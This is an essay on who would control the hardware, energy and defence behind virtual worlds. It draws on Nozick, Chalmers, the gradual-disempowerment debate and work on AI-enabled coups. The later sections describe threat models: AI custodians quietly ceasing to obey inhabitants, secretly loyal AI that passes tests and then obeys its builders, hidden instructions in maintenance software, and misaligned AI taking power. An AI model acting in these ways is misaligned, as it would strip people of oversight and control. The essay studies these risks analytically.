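# Who Would Control the Physical World If People Lived in Simulations

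## What people in a simulation would still depend on

David Chalmers's *Précis of Reality+* defines a virtual world as an interactive, computer-generated environment, and virtual reality as the immersive kind, which people now enter through a headset. People living in one would still depend on physical hardware, energy, buildings, life support and territory. Someone or something would have to run all of these, which raises the question of who would control them and what the inhabitants could do if they came to dislike the arrangement. No such society exists, so most of what philosophers have written about it is argument rather than observation.

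The American philosopher Robert Nozick was early to raise the question of who would maintain the machines, but he set it aside. In *The Experience Machine*, a short section of chapter 3 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks the reader to imagine floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate the brain through electrodes. The person has experiences chosen beforehand from a large library, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and doesn't know they are in the tank. Every two years, they come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the experiences for the next two. Others can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to serve them. Nozick adds in a parenthesis: "Ignore problems such as who will service the machines if everyone plugs in."

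Nozick could reasonably set aside the question of who would maintain the machines, because he wanted to know whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. He took their reluctance to plug in, which later surveys bear out, as a sign that something does. If the machines could break down, people might refuse for that reason instead. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he added that the machines come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", so nobody has to stay unplugged to help others. Calling these beings trustworthy assumes away the question of whether they would keep the tanks running, and on whose terms. In Joseph Vukov's recent retelling, *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* in *Church Life Journal*, an operator sits at a console, types in each customer's wishes and powers up the machine. Vukov also lets everyone who wants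 to plug in do so, which would leave nobody at the console if the operator wanted to.

### The reality machine

Chalmers describes a different machine, which he calls the reality machine. *The Virtual Society* (Rodley, 2025), a master's thesis that builds on Chalmers's work, compares the two. They are alike only in giving the user a simulated life distinct from the physical one. Events in Nozick's tank follow a script, while events in a reality machine depend on the user's choices. Nozick's subject is unaware of the tank and meets only simulated people. Users of the reality machine know where they are, meet other real people there and can leave when they like. Nozick's subject can leave only for the scheduled break, and even the longer version, ten hours in two years, is about one hour in 1,750.

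Nozick loosened one of these conditions in 1989, when he imagined everyone floating in the same tank and sharing a coordinated illusion. He found this less objectionable, but still objectionable. Chalmers thinks the differences are large enough to make a good life possible in a virtual world. He points out in his *Online Appendices for Reality+* that with present devices, every virtual action begins as a physical one. A person decides to go left, presses a button, and goes left in the virtual world, so the virtual action is free if the button press is.

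People in Nozick's tanks could not supervise whoever serviced the machines, because they do not know the machines exist, but people in a reality machine could argue about the power supply, vote on it, hire engineers and log out to inspect the work. A world that many people share can also fail for all of them at once. Rodley contrasts this with a town in a blackout, where the residents can still meet and trade. If a virtual community's servers and backups fail, every citizen loses the community. He concludes that the means of keeping those systems running, and who or what owns them, matter as much to such a community as food and water.

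### Three ways of living inside

How bad a failure would be, and whether anyone could walk away from it, depends on how much of the person has moved in.

Some people might spend most of their waking hours in virtual worlds and still eat, sleep and see the dentist in the physical one. Vukov quotes a 2000 *Forbes* piece in which Nozick predicts that many people will choose to spend "most of their days and nights that way" and that the rest will find the choice deeply disturbing. The technology exists in a rough form. Rodley cites figures showing that VRChat, a set of social virtual spaces, has thousands to tens of thousands of players at any given time. If the power or the servers fail, these people can take off the headset. They may lose a good deal, including friends they know nowhere else and property that exists only on the machines of the operator, meaning the person, company or state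 that runs the hardware and can alter or stop the world. But they will still be alive, and they can exit by living outside or moving to another virtual world. Exit could get harder even if nobody forbids it, for example for a person who has given up a home or stopped practising a trade.

Full immersion would mean living in Nozick's tank, or in a reality machine with a tank attached, where machines keep the body alive and a brain interface supplies what the person senses. This is a long way off, though *Tricycle*, a Buddhist magazine, quotes Chalmers's guess that virtual realities will be indistinguishable from the non-virtual world in a century. If only the simulation stops, the person wakes up in the tank, provided its builders designed it to release people safely. If life support stops, the person dies, within minutes if a machine was doing the breathing and within days if it was only supplying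 water. To get out, the person would need working equipment, a body that can still stand after years of floating, and somewhere to go.

Leaving a simulation would also require knowing that one was out. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem recognized this in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), where he used the name "phantomatics" for a two-way link between a brain and a machine that feeds it artificial sensations. Such a machine could simulate the experience of leaving, so the person inside would depend on it even to know that the session had ended. Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* asks how the script in Nozick's experience machine could match what the person in the tank decides. One of his answers is a Brain Control Experience Machine, which steers beliefs, desires and decisions without changing the feeling of being in control. Chalmers presents it as a puzzle about free will, but an operator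 with such a device would also control whether anyone wanted to leave.

A digital person has no biological body at all and runs as software; "upload" and "emulation" are other names for the same thing. Nobody knows how to make one, or whether one would be conscious. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), an interview, Chalmers says that he expects uploads to be conscious but could be wrong, and he would always keep "some people anchored in biology" in case consciousness requires it. (Those people could also mind the machines, though that is not his reason.)

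A power cut would do digital people little harm if the storage survived. The program would stop and could later resume from the same state, and they would sense no gap. If the storage were lost and no copy existed elsewhere, they would die. Never restarting the program would have much the same effect, and whoever controls the switch could do this without violence by leaving it off. Digital people also could not leave the simulation in the ordinary sense, at least after what Chalmers calls destructive uploading, in which the procedure destroys the original brain. They could still move to other hardware or into a robot body, but somebody would own those too. It is also disputed whether the copy that arrives is the person who left. Chalmers is unsure, and leans towards Derek Parfit's view that there may be no deep fact about it.

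### What someone has to do outside

All three kinds of inhabitant would need others to do much the same maintenance, political and defence tasks for them. This list is an inference from how data centres and states work now, since nobody has watched a virtual society run for long enough to base it on experience.

Maintenance is the need Nozick mentions in his parenthesis. Chips and disks fail, and replacing them takes factories, which in turn need mines, pure water, chemical suppliers and many skilled people or capable machines. Servers need cooling and uninterrupted electricity. People in tanks also need food, medicine and a working pump. All of this depends on technical knowledge, which can be lost. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in single rooms underground, where a global Machine provides air, food and conversation. They lose the use of the respirators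 that would have let them visit the surface. Some time later, the Machine and the apparatus that mends it both break down, nobody remembers how to repair either, and the civilisation dies.

People in a simulation would not see most of the physical systems they depend on. Chalmers expects "virtual abundance", in which a virtual world can copy important material goods instantly for everyone, so each person may have an island. Rodley infers that inhabitants would need to do much less labour. A second island costs almost nothing, but the chips and electricity that run it are as scarce as ever, and other people may want them.

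People in a simulation would still depend on politics, because the servers running it would be in some state's territory. Somebody owns a server, a court can order its seizure, a legislature can tax its electricity or ration it in a shortage, and treaties may determine whether foreign firms can supply its chips. Every year someone has to decide how much money to spend on new equipment and how much on roads, housing or other computing. The law would matter even more to digital people, because it would determine whether they are persons with a claim on the hardware or are files that belong to its owner.

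Defence means protection against sabotage, seizure and disaster. An enemy can cut a cable or corrupt the control software, and a flood or solar storm can damage the hardware. Keeping copies at many sites protects fairly well against sabotage and disaster but poorly against seizure. An army or creditor that takes over a working site has power over everyone running on it, and each spare copy of a digital person is another that somebody could steal and run.

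### Work, authority and leverage

People can leave these tasks to others without losing control of them. Most people today could not repair a power station, but they do not feel ruled by those who can. Doing the work is different from having authority over it, and both are different from having leverage over the people who do it. Authority is the right to give orders, and leverage is the ability to impose consequences on those who ignore them. In a city with a public water company, the engineers do the work. The council has authority, since it sets the budget and can dismiss the director. The residents have leverage because they vote and pay the bills, and the engineers have some too because they can strike.

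Inhabitants of a virtual world could give up nearly all the work and keep the other two, or they could keep some of the work as well. Someone in a headset can operate a repair robot, and a digital person could presumably run one directly. Members of a virtual society might therefore maintain the physical systems it runs on without anyone leaving it permanently.

Inhabitants would be in danger if they had formal authority over the substrate but no leverage to enforce it. Suppose they have entrusted the substrate to a custodian, which might be an AI system or an institution. Their parliament passes a budget, and the custodian acknowledges it but does something else. If the inhabitants have no labour to withhold, no money the custodian needs and no force, they cannot make it comply. People who take off the headset to work and vote still have some leverage. People in tanks have almost none, because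 the custodian also controls whether the tanks open. It is less clear how much leverage digital people would have. They might do valuable work, which normally gives workers leverage, but an operator could respond to a strike by restoring last month's copy of a worker, which no employer has been able to do before.

This dependence raises two worries. The first is that AI systems would take over the work because they did it better, and would gain control as a result. Damien Broderick explored this in his science fiction novel *The Judas Mandala* (1982). As he described it to Chalmers, most of humanity dreams its life away in imaginary worlds under the "somewhat sentimental stewardship" of very fast hybrids of AI and uploaded human minds. The second worry is that a few human beings would be in charge, with or without AI to do the labour. In the introduction to *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers warns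 of a metaverse in which corporations are the all-powerful and all-knowing gods of the worlds they create. One reply to both worries is that people may reasonably leave the physical world to a custodian who deserves their trust, like Nozick's friendly aliens. Another is that people need not rely on trust, because they could design their world so that its inhabitants kept control of the machinery that runs it.

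The disagreement between these positions is as much about facts as about values. If few people moved in for good, or if those who did kept voting and working outside, people would keep much of their leverage and both worries would shrink. The conduct of companies that run virtual worlds today is some evidence of how operators treat users who find it hard to leave. Both replies also need to address whether inhabitants could tell that an AI custodian more capable than themselves had stopped doing what they asked, and whether they could still take back control by then.

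## The argument that AI systems would end up in control

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation in them. They call this gradual disempowerment. In most accounts of AI taking control, a system pursues power and seizes it suddenly, but small improvements in AI could cause gradual disempowerment without any system seeking power. Their argument concerns society as it exists, where most people live and work in the physical world. The process could plausibly go further if people spent their lives in simulations, but nobody has tested this extension of the argument.

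### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large institutions serve people as well as they do because people control them, both explicitly and implicitly. People exercise explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have implicit control because economies and states have never been able to function without them. A government that ruins its citizens has less to tax and fewer willing soldiers. Clerks and police officers can also stop a policy if enough of them refuse to carry it out.

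David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, makes a stronger historical claim in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He thinks liberal democracy spread because educated and free citizens made states richer and better at war, and that moral enlightenment had little to do with it. Historians could dispute this, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people have had some of their influence because states and firms needed them.

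AI would remove the state's need for its citizens. If machines do the work more cheaply than people, firms stop paying wages and the state gets its revenue from AI companies instead of workers. If machines also do the fighting and the paperwork, the state no longer depends on the loyalty of soldiers or clerks. Citizens could still vote, but elected officials would have fewer reasons to give them what they want and could more easily ignore them between elections.

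*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. The paper claims that most citizens of its examples, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Correcting the error makes the comparison more useful here, because Saudi citizens are fairly comfortable and still have little say over who governs them. Inhabitants of a virtual world could end up in much the same position.

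People would lose influence over culture as AI systems came to produce most of what they read and watch. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critique of the paper, calls one of its points about culture great. In the past, cultures that made their members unproductive or killed them tended to die out, which kept cultures within certain limits. Those limits would disappear once nobody needed human labour. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and culture, adds AI companions as another influence. It argues that companions and synthetic media work by the same mechanisms as social media algorithms, but faster and more deeply.

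Each of these losses would speed up the others. Suppose an industry that profits from automation pays for much of the media. Its audience comes to admire automation and votes for politicians who regulate it lightly, so firms automate more and the industry has more to spend. Everyone involved has an ordinary reason for what they do. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely increasingly on AI advisers, which would at first help them represent their voters better. Each adviser could be doing exactly what its user asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event.

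The argument's strongest claim is that the loss of control would be effectively irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for this. People would have to lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they would have to permanently lose every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on AI is not enough, because people can delegate and still keep control. Someone could therefore accept every earlier step of the argument and still think that people would recover.

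Duvenaud expects the danger to come late. He imagines a long period in which people live in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce, and people who produce nothing have to compete for it with productive machines. His personal estimate is a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be lost by 2100. He concedes that he has no decisive argument against people collecting a small rent for ever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story.

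### A population that has moved inside

Virtual life comes up a few times in this debate, mostly in passing. Davidson suggests that, at worst, the world's leaders could upload themselves or sit in a bunker while "ferocious economic/military competition unfolds above", then take charge of whatever their AI delegates had won. One person who replied to him imagined a state that forces everyone to upload to save money, and another that keeps only a simulation replaying humanity's best days. Which kind of outcome follows depends on whether the AI delegates still obey people, and gradual disempowerment puts that in doubt.

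Applied to a whole population, the argument would be roughly that inhabitants give up outside work because a custodian does it better and life inside is more pleasant. They then lose the power to strike and the knowledge that comes with a job, such as an engineer's knowledge that the cooling pumps are overdue for replacement.

People living in a simulation would then stop observing conditions outside it. City residents notice brownouts, closed hospitals and soldiers in the street without trying, but people in a simulation would see only what somebody chose to relay to them. They could become uninformed without the AI custodian deceiving anyone. If nobody had asked about the water supply for years, for example, the custodian might reasonably stop preparing the report.

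In time they would also care less about the outside. A person whose friends, home and reputation are all inside has good reason to mind about the rules of the virtual world and little reason to mind about who inspects a substation. Following outside politics would take time away from that life, and one vote rarely changes a result. (Whether people really do withdraw from politics in this way is an empirical question, and the evidence on turnout bears on it.)

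Now suppose the custodian proposes to take over the inspection office, which costs money and has found no faults in ten years. The inhabitants' parliament agrees, since none of its members has ever seen a power station. Nobody has tried to gain control, and the decision may be sensible given what the members know. But the inhabitants have lost their only independent source of information about the machinery that keeps them alive, so they will find the next proposal harder to judge.

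Inhabitants would also lose influence as consumers. Davidson expects people to steer the economy through what they buy, but people in a simulation would be buying virtual islands and costumes from its operator. Those purchases would have little effect on how the power grid operates.

Competition for resources would depend on whether the inhabitants had bodies. Duvenaud imagines a government that comes to see ten or a hundred people on an acre of land as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual beings. The same complaint would apply to a hundred people in tanks. If they were digital people, and each needed no more resources than one of those beings, they would take up at most one ten-thousandth of the capacity, so there would be much less reason to get rid of them. However, they would need the same chips as the AI systems, and a custodian short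 of computing power could pause them to make room.

### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Davidson does not believe this process would disempower everyone. He thinks the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what its users want, or leave a small number of people in charge. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, total human disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes his notes as very rough, but they are the most detailed criticism of the paper, and several people, including Kulveit, replied to them.

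He first argues that although people would earn no wages, some would still own shares and land. Unless the law grants AI systems income of their own, all income would go to these human owners, who could have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, and governments could tax anything above that.

Kulveit, replying to Davidson, points out that property and taxation work only while the state enforces them, so people would depend more on the state just as it stopped needing them. Davidson answers that property already depends completely on the state. This is true, but according to another reply, losing property would do more harm. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Inhabitants of a simulation would be in the pensioner's position, and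 those in tanks could not even go to court in person.

Legal authority may not keep people in control either. Kulveit notes that Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who once had considerable say over the money and now has almost none. Duvenaud adds that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet missed out on most of the new wealth. One commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way because they knew what could happen to them. On this reading, the history fits a violent AI takeover better than a gradual one. This is a good objection about kings, but it doesn't cover the aristocracy. It also assumes that rulers notice they are losing power and fight back, and people living in simulations might do neither if they had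 stopped following outside affairs.

Davidson's main argument is that if alignment has been solved, leaders can ask a truthful and very capable AI where current policy is heading, and it will warn them. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, so they should be able to agree on a way out. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly claims that corrigibility would solve gradual disempowerment. Corrigible AI accepts correction from the people responsible for it, so they could always reverse a bad decision.

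Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the people at the top end up signing what the systems produce. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. Inhabitants would face the same choice with their custodian. A custodian told to serve "the society" would have to decide for itself what the society wants on every question its members had not considered, while one told to obey certain officials would let those officials rule everyone else.

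Good advice may also go unheard. Another reply to Davidson is to ask why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers now, a pattern Steve Byrnes calls "conservation of wisdom". Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise an effective protest. In a virtual world, the adviser would also run on hardware the custodian controls and learn about the outside from the custodian's sensors, so even a perfectly honest adviser could have nothing to report.

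Davidson also argues that a gradual danger gives people time to respond. They would understand the problem much better once it had begun, and they would all have a strong reason to act if they all stood to lose. This is a strong reply, perhaps his strongest, for people living outside simulations. It is much weaker for inhabitants, because they would have given up the everyday contact with the physical world through which people notice that something is wrong.

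One of the paper's authors doubts that noticing would be enough, even for powerful people. A leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI do whatever it wants afterwards. Others would then have to make the same deal or fall behind.

Davidson tries to build the best case for the view he rejects. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells them unwelcome things about the future. People adopt ideologies that justify handing over more control. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value they create to their own purposes. Davidson finds this scenario coherent and more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely.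 He thinks partial misalignment might not last, because people would set millions of AI researchers to work on it. Those researchers would either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, in which case the scenario becomes the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, and others who write about gradual scenarios, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or a collapse in the supply of chips could halt that progress. Whether this would help people living in a simulation depends on when it happened. An early interruption would make human workers valuable again and restore some of their leverage, but in a late one, the systems that maintained the substrate would be failing when people could no longer maintain it themselves.

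### Which comes first, retreat or loss of control

So far the argument has assumed that people enter simulations and then lose control of the physical world. They might instead lose control first and then enter simulations, since people with no role outside may see little reason to stay there. The two processes could also reinforce each other.

*Memetic Capture* gives some support to the view that retreat comes first. It calls culture the "entry point" of disempowerment because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. On that view, an absorbing virtual world could weaken people's interest in governing while they still had jobs and votes. The paper says that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites only one work, from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim.

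Davidson read Kulveit and colleagues as arguing that people would lose their economic power first, and then their influence over culture and the state. Duvenaud's families in luxury apartments fit that order, since they have made peace with "kind of opting out of the economy". But losing a job does not by itself lead someone to live in a simulation. In the pathway *Dimensional Characterization* describes, displaced workers cannot afford to meet their basic needs, and somebody else would have to pay for their simulation tanks.

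Duvenaud also expects many unemployed citizens to become more politically active rather than retreat. If their only income were a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, they could get more only by campaigning for it, and they would have plenty of time to do so. He predicts that governments would respond by restricting civil liberties. This next step is speculation, but a government might also find it easier to offer free virtual worlds to people who would otherwise block roads in protest. People who had lost influence would then retreat into those worlds, even though they had not wanted to leave politics.

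Retreat and loss of control may reinforce each other, but the outcome depends on how strongly they do. Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state should drag one another down when, starting from a good position, they might equally hold one another up. Suppose that each unit of lost influence leads to *a* units of retreat, and each unit of retreat leads to *b* more units of lost influence. The initial loss is then multiplied by 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *ab*) if *ab* is below 1. The loss doubles if *ab* is 0.5 and grows tenfold if it is 0.9. If *ab* is 1 or more, any initial loss, however small, grows until no influence remains. Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, so showing that a feedback loop exists would not show how much influence people would lose.

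AI could also cause both trends separately, by making virtual worlds more attractive and human workers less useful at the same time. The two would then rise together even if neither affected the other. The possibilities lead to different expectations:

| Causal order | What would change first | Who would go in | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat causes loss of control | Time spent inside, while people still have jobs and influence | People with good prospects outside as well as poor ones | Limits on immersion, or duties that bring people out |
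| Loss of control causes retreat | Wages and political influence | Mostly people who have lost work or status | Income and real roles outside |
| Each reinforces the other | Either one, after which both speed up | Displaced people, then friends who follow them | Early action on both |
| AI causes both separately | Neither, as both track progress in AI | People drawn by better worlds, whether or not they have lost work | Separate measures for each |

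Timing alone could not settle the question, because people might retreat into simulations in anticipation of losing their jobs. Better evidence would come from comparing similar places with and without cheap immersive worlds, or from giving some displaced workers new roles and seeing whether they left the simulations.

### Models, measurements and remedies

Researchers have begun to model parts of the process. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain in which human inefficiency leads people to delegate more to AI, their abilities then waste away, and they become less and less able to resist.

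*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a similar idea with two linked equations, one for human capability and one for delegation. It also simulates 100 people over 200 steps, with occasional crises. Past a critical threshold in the model, delegation and loss of skill increase each other, and the decline cannot be reversed. The paper estimates the rate of decline as −ln(1 − *decline*)/*t*, so someone who lost 20 per cent of a skill in one year would have a rate of about 0.22 a year. It leaves randomised trials of the key rates to future work. Until someone runs them, the threshold is only a result of the equations. The threshold also applies only to skill, which people could lose while keeping legal and political control.

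*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's actual use of language models. It examines individual episodes in which relying on an AI leaves someone with a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. An inhabitant whose only information about the power supply came from a custodian would be at risk of this, although deferring to an AI is not disempowerment in itself. The paper treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent, structural condition in which people have fewer and fewer ways to act on the systems around them. A count of troubling conversations therefore could not show how much influence a population had left.

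Duvenaud described to Wiblin a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index that comes closer to that. It would track how much agency people are losing over time. To distinguish the causal orders above, it would also have to record how much time people spend in virtual worlds and whether they had already lost their work or influence before entering them.

Kulveit and colleagues call for technical research and governance aimed specifically at the gradual loss of human influence. They argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, and they concede that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan. Duvenaud mentions several early projects. One would train language models only on text from before a certain date, test how well they predict what happened next, and use the method to forecast the effects of today's policies. Another would give the written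 principles that govern an AI system the legal and social weight of a national constitution. A third, Workshop Labs, aims to let people own digital "clones" of their expertise, which would prolong the period in which AI needs human contributions.

That last idea would suit a virtual society because its members could earn outside income from their clones without leaving. But the operator might control the hardware the clones ran on.

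Other proposals concern money. The token tax would charge for AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. Its proponents want it passed soon, while governments still depend on their citizens. Davidson sketches a scheme in which the state gives everyone money from taxes on AI, requires them to invest it and lets them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new political decision every year. The state would still have to enforce their ownership, so inhabitants would need some influence over the state for as long as they lived on the returns.

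Davidson objects to remedies that aim to keep AI from replacing people, and he thinks many of the paper's suggestions have that aim. He thinks that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake once there is strong evidence that an AI system is deeply aligned.

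## The argument that a small group would end up in control

A deeply aligned AI system would still take instructions from somebody. If it took them from a few people, its reliability would make those people more powerful. Davidson, who doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control, takes this danger much more seriously.

A small group could end up running the physical world in two ways. The operators of virtual worlds could rule the inhabitants, because they control the machines that the inhabitants need. Or people who stayed outside could become so much richer that the inhabitants' wishes stopped mattering, even if nobody intended this.

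### Companies as gods

In a 2022 interview in Epoché Magazine's *The Near and Far Out*, Chalmers again compared the creators of virtual worlds to gods. The interview took place in Altspace, a social virtual reality app that Microsoft owned and closed the following year. His interviewers had prepared the room but could not remove the Windows logo behind them. Microsoft could in principle observe the whole conversation and use advertising to manipulate the people in it. Chalmers holds that virtual worlds are as real as the physical one, so he finds it a "volatile situation" for corporations to own nearly all of a person's world.

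The comparison with gods fits what happens inside the simulation. Like a landlord, an operator can evict someone, but it can also remove their door, change what other people hear them say, or make their home disappear. Outside the simulation, the operator is much weaker. It has to buy electricity and obey the courts of the country it operates in, and it may rent its servers from another firm. Its customers can also take off their headsets. The comparison fits best if the operator owns its hardware and the inhabitants can't leave.

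Chalmers thinks the danger comes from domination and ignorance rather than from the world being virtual. In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulation without their consent or knowledge. He imagines people kept the same way on a distant planet, without a simulation, with their memories wiped and their surroundings almost completely controlled, and finds this just as bad. Philosophers use "domination" to mean being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it does, so an operator who had treated everyone well for fifty years would still dominate them.

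He hopes that nobody will own the metaverse, just as nobody owns the internet. Companies would run parts of it, and users would own or control much of the rest. Competition would then restrain each operator, because badly treated inhabitants could go elsewhere. This hope is reasonable for people who can take their friends and belongings with them, but weaker for digital people, who can move only if their current operator releases a copy. Competing worlds might also all run in the same company's data centres, so moving between them would not free anyone from that company.

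### Who would control the hardware

Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly*, an essay written in about mid-2023 by the AI research firm's founder, Daniel Faggella, argues that whoever controls the hardware that runs digital worlds "effectively controls human destiny". Faggella expects people to move their work, friendships and love lives into these worlds until they spend most of their time there. He predicts that for the rest of the century, all competition between the most powerful states and organisations will be about controlling that hardware.

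This forecast has little evidence behind it. Faggella relies on analogies with mass extinctions and the steam engine, on social trends in Japan, and on a leaked Google memo about open-source AI. None of these could show that great powers will stop competing over territory or oil. His claim about human destiny is more plausible if people live in simulations, but it still confuses the power to cut people off with control over their lives. An electricity company can cut off a hospital but does not run it. If the company threatened to do so in order to choose the surgeons, the state would step in. An operator would control people's lives only if it could carry out its threats selectively and nobody outside could punish it.

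Faggella compares five groups that might win control. He expects infrastructure companies to earn a safe income but not the largest one, and likens them to people who sold shovels in a gold rush. He expects open-source rivals to catch up with the developers of the leading AI models. Governments have armies and laws but little technical skill, and he gives intergovernmental bodies no chance. He thinks companies such as Apple and Google are the most likely to win, because they control how users reach everything else.

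That ranking fits badly with Faggella's thesis. If controlling the hardware means controlling human destiny, the companies that own it should rank near the top. He puts them lower because they could exploit their position only by holding the hardware hostage, which he treats as a weakness. But being able to do that would give them enormous power over people whose lives depended on the machines. His order makes more sense for today's internet, where a popular interface is valuable and customers can put down their phones.

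The state would probably have the most control over a population living inside simulations, at least while it remained stronger than the companies on its territory, because, as Faggella points out, governments own the guns. He suggests that a defence agency might take over an AI developer through a contract the developer could not refuse. But soldiers who seized a data centre would still need someone to run it, so the company's engineers would have some bargaining power. The small group in charge might then be a few officials and executives who needed each other.

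Antitrust law might prevent one company from owning the headsets, the virtual worlds and the servers. Faggella doubts that American regulators would use it firmly. He cites the lawsuit that Epic Games, a video game company, brought against Apple in 2020 over its control of the App Store and lost. He is somewhat too pessimistic about the result, since the court also ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. Still, the order left Apple in charge of the store. Antitrust law would help most in the early years, while operators still had to obey courts, and it would do little against a state that had taken over the servers.

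### Ruling without soldiers or officials

Until now, anyone who wanted to rule a country has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Rodley quotes the educational video maker CGP Grey's line "No man rules alone", but thinks it would not hold in a virtual society, where a tyrant with complete control of the simulation could torture everyone in it from his own computer.

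The tyrant would need fewer helpers because software can enforce its own rules. A government that wants to stop people leaving a city has to post guards on the roads, and the guards may take bribes or join the people leaving. The operator of a simulation can delete the road instead. Rodley compares such rules to the rule in a racing game that a player has to complete a lap to score a point. Nobody needs to persuade the player to accept it, because there is no other way to score. He also suggests that a virtual court could teleport a person to their trial. A tyrant could use the same command to put someone in a cell, and there would be no police officer to refuse the order.

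Code can fail. Rodley mentions racing games in which players found glitches that let them skip much of the track and still complete a lap. Prisoners in a simulation might escape through a similar glitch, though the operator could then fix it.

The rules also apply automatically only inside the simulation. People outside still have to replace the disks and guard the building. Rodley imagines a malicious citizen, Renholm, who leaves the simulation to tamper with its hardware. The society needs guards outside to stop him, but guards who shared his aims could rule everyone inside. Rodley proposes safeguards, but these would have to constrain the only people who can reach the machines. As long as those people are human, however, they also limit the operator's power, because they can strike, quarrel with one another or tell outsiders what is happening.

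Advanced AI could remove that check. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument about existing states. Heads of government or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, so no soldier or clerk could refuse their orders. Leaders of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems that would pass every test and then obey those leaders once an army had deployed them. A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who opposed them.

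Each of these methods would be easier for someone ruling a virtual society, although the paper does not discuss one. An operator could replace the human engineers with robots that obeyed only him. The company that supplied the maintenance software could hide an instruction in it that inhabitants would struggle to find, because they would see the machinery only through that software. If the operator rented out weaker AI advisers than the ones he used, the inhabitants would be at a disadvantage in every dispute with him. Software would replace the police inside the simulation, and AI would replace the engineers and guards outside it, so one person might be enough to rule.

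The three authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would make a coup harder because the plotters would need to control more than one company's systems. It would also help a virtual society, as long as no single supplier's systems were enough to control the power supply, the servers and the buildings.

A ruler who replaced all his human helpers with AI would also risk losing power to it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. This risk could deter a careful person from trying, but the inhabitants would be powerless whether the ruler or the AI ended up in control.

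### Rulers whom nobody could remove

Even the most secure dictators have died, and their successors have often changed course. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks digital people might not be able to hope for such a change. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he points out that whoever sets up a virtual environment could program it to return to an earlier state, along with the people in it, if a new leader took power or another religion became dominant.

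The essay's final section describes how this could happen even in a community of digital people that started out with basic rights. The community forms its own government, which turns authoritarian and repeals those rights. Its leader then gets access to the source code, or uses robots to alter the server, and reprograms the environment so that nobody can take his place. If a revolt were about to succeed, the software would block it or restore last week's version of everyone. The rebels would not remember having rebelled. (An operator could do less to people with biological bodies. He could rebuild the palace they had stormed, but they would remember storming it unless he could also alter their brains.)

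In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky describes what has prevented permanent rule so far. Rulers age and die, and younger generations with other values replace their supporters. Governments cannot watch everyone, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Many elected governments also want to improve their societies rather than keep them unchanged. Digital people need not age, and their environment need not run short of anything as long as the server keeps running. A ruler could also make copies of himself to monitor people.

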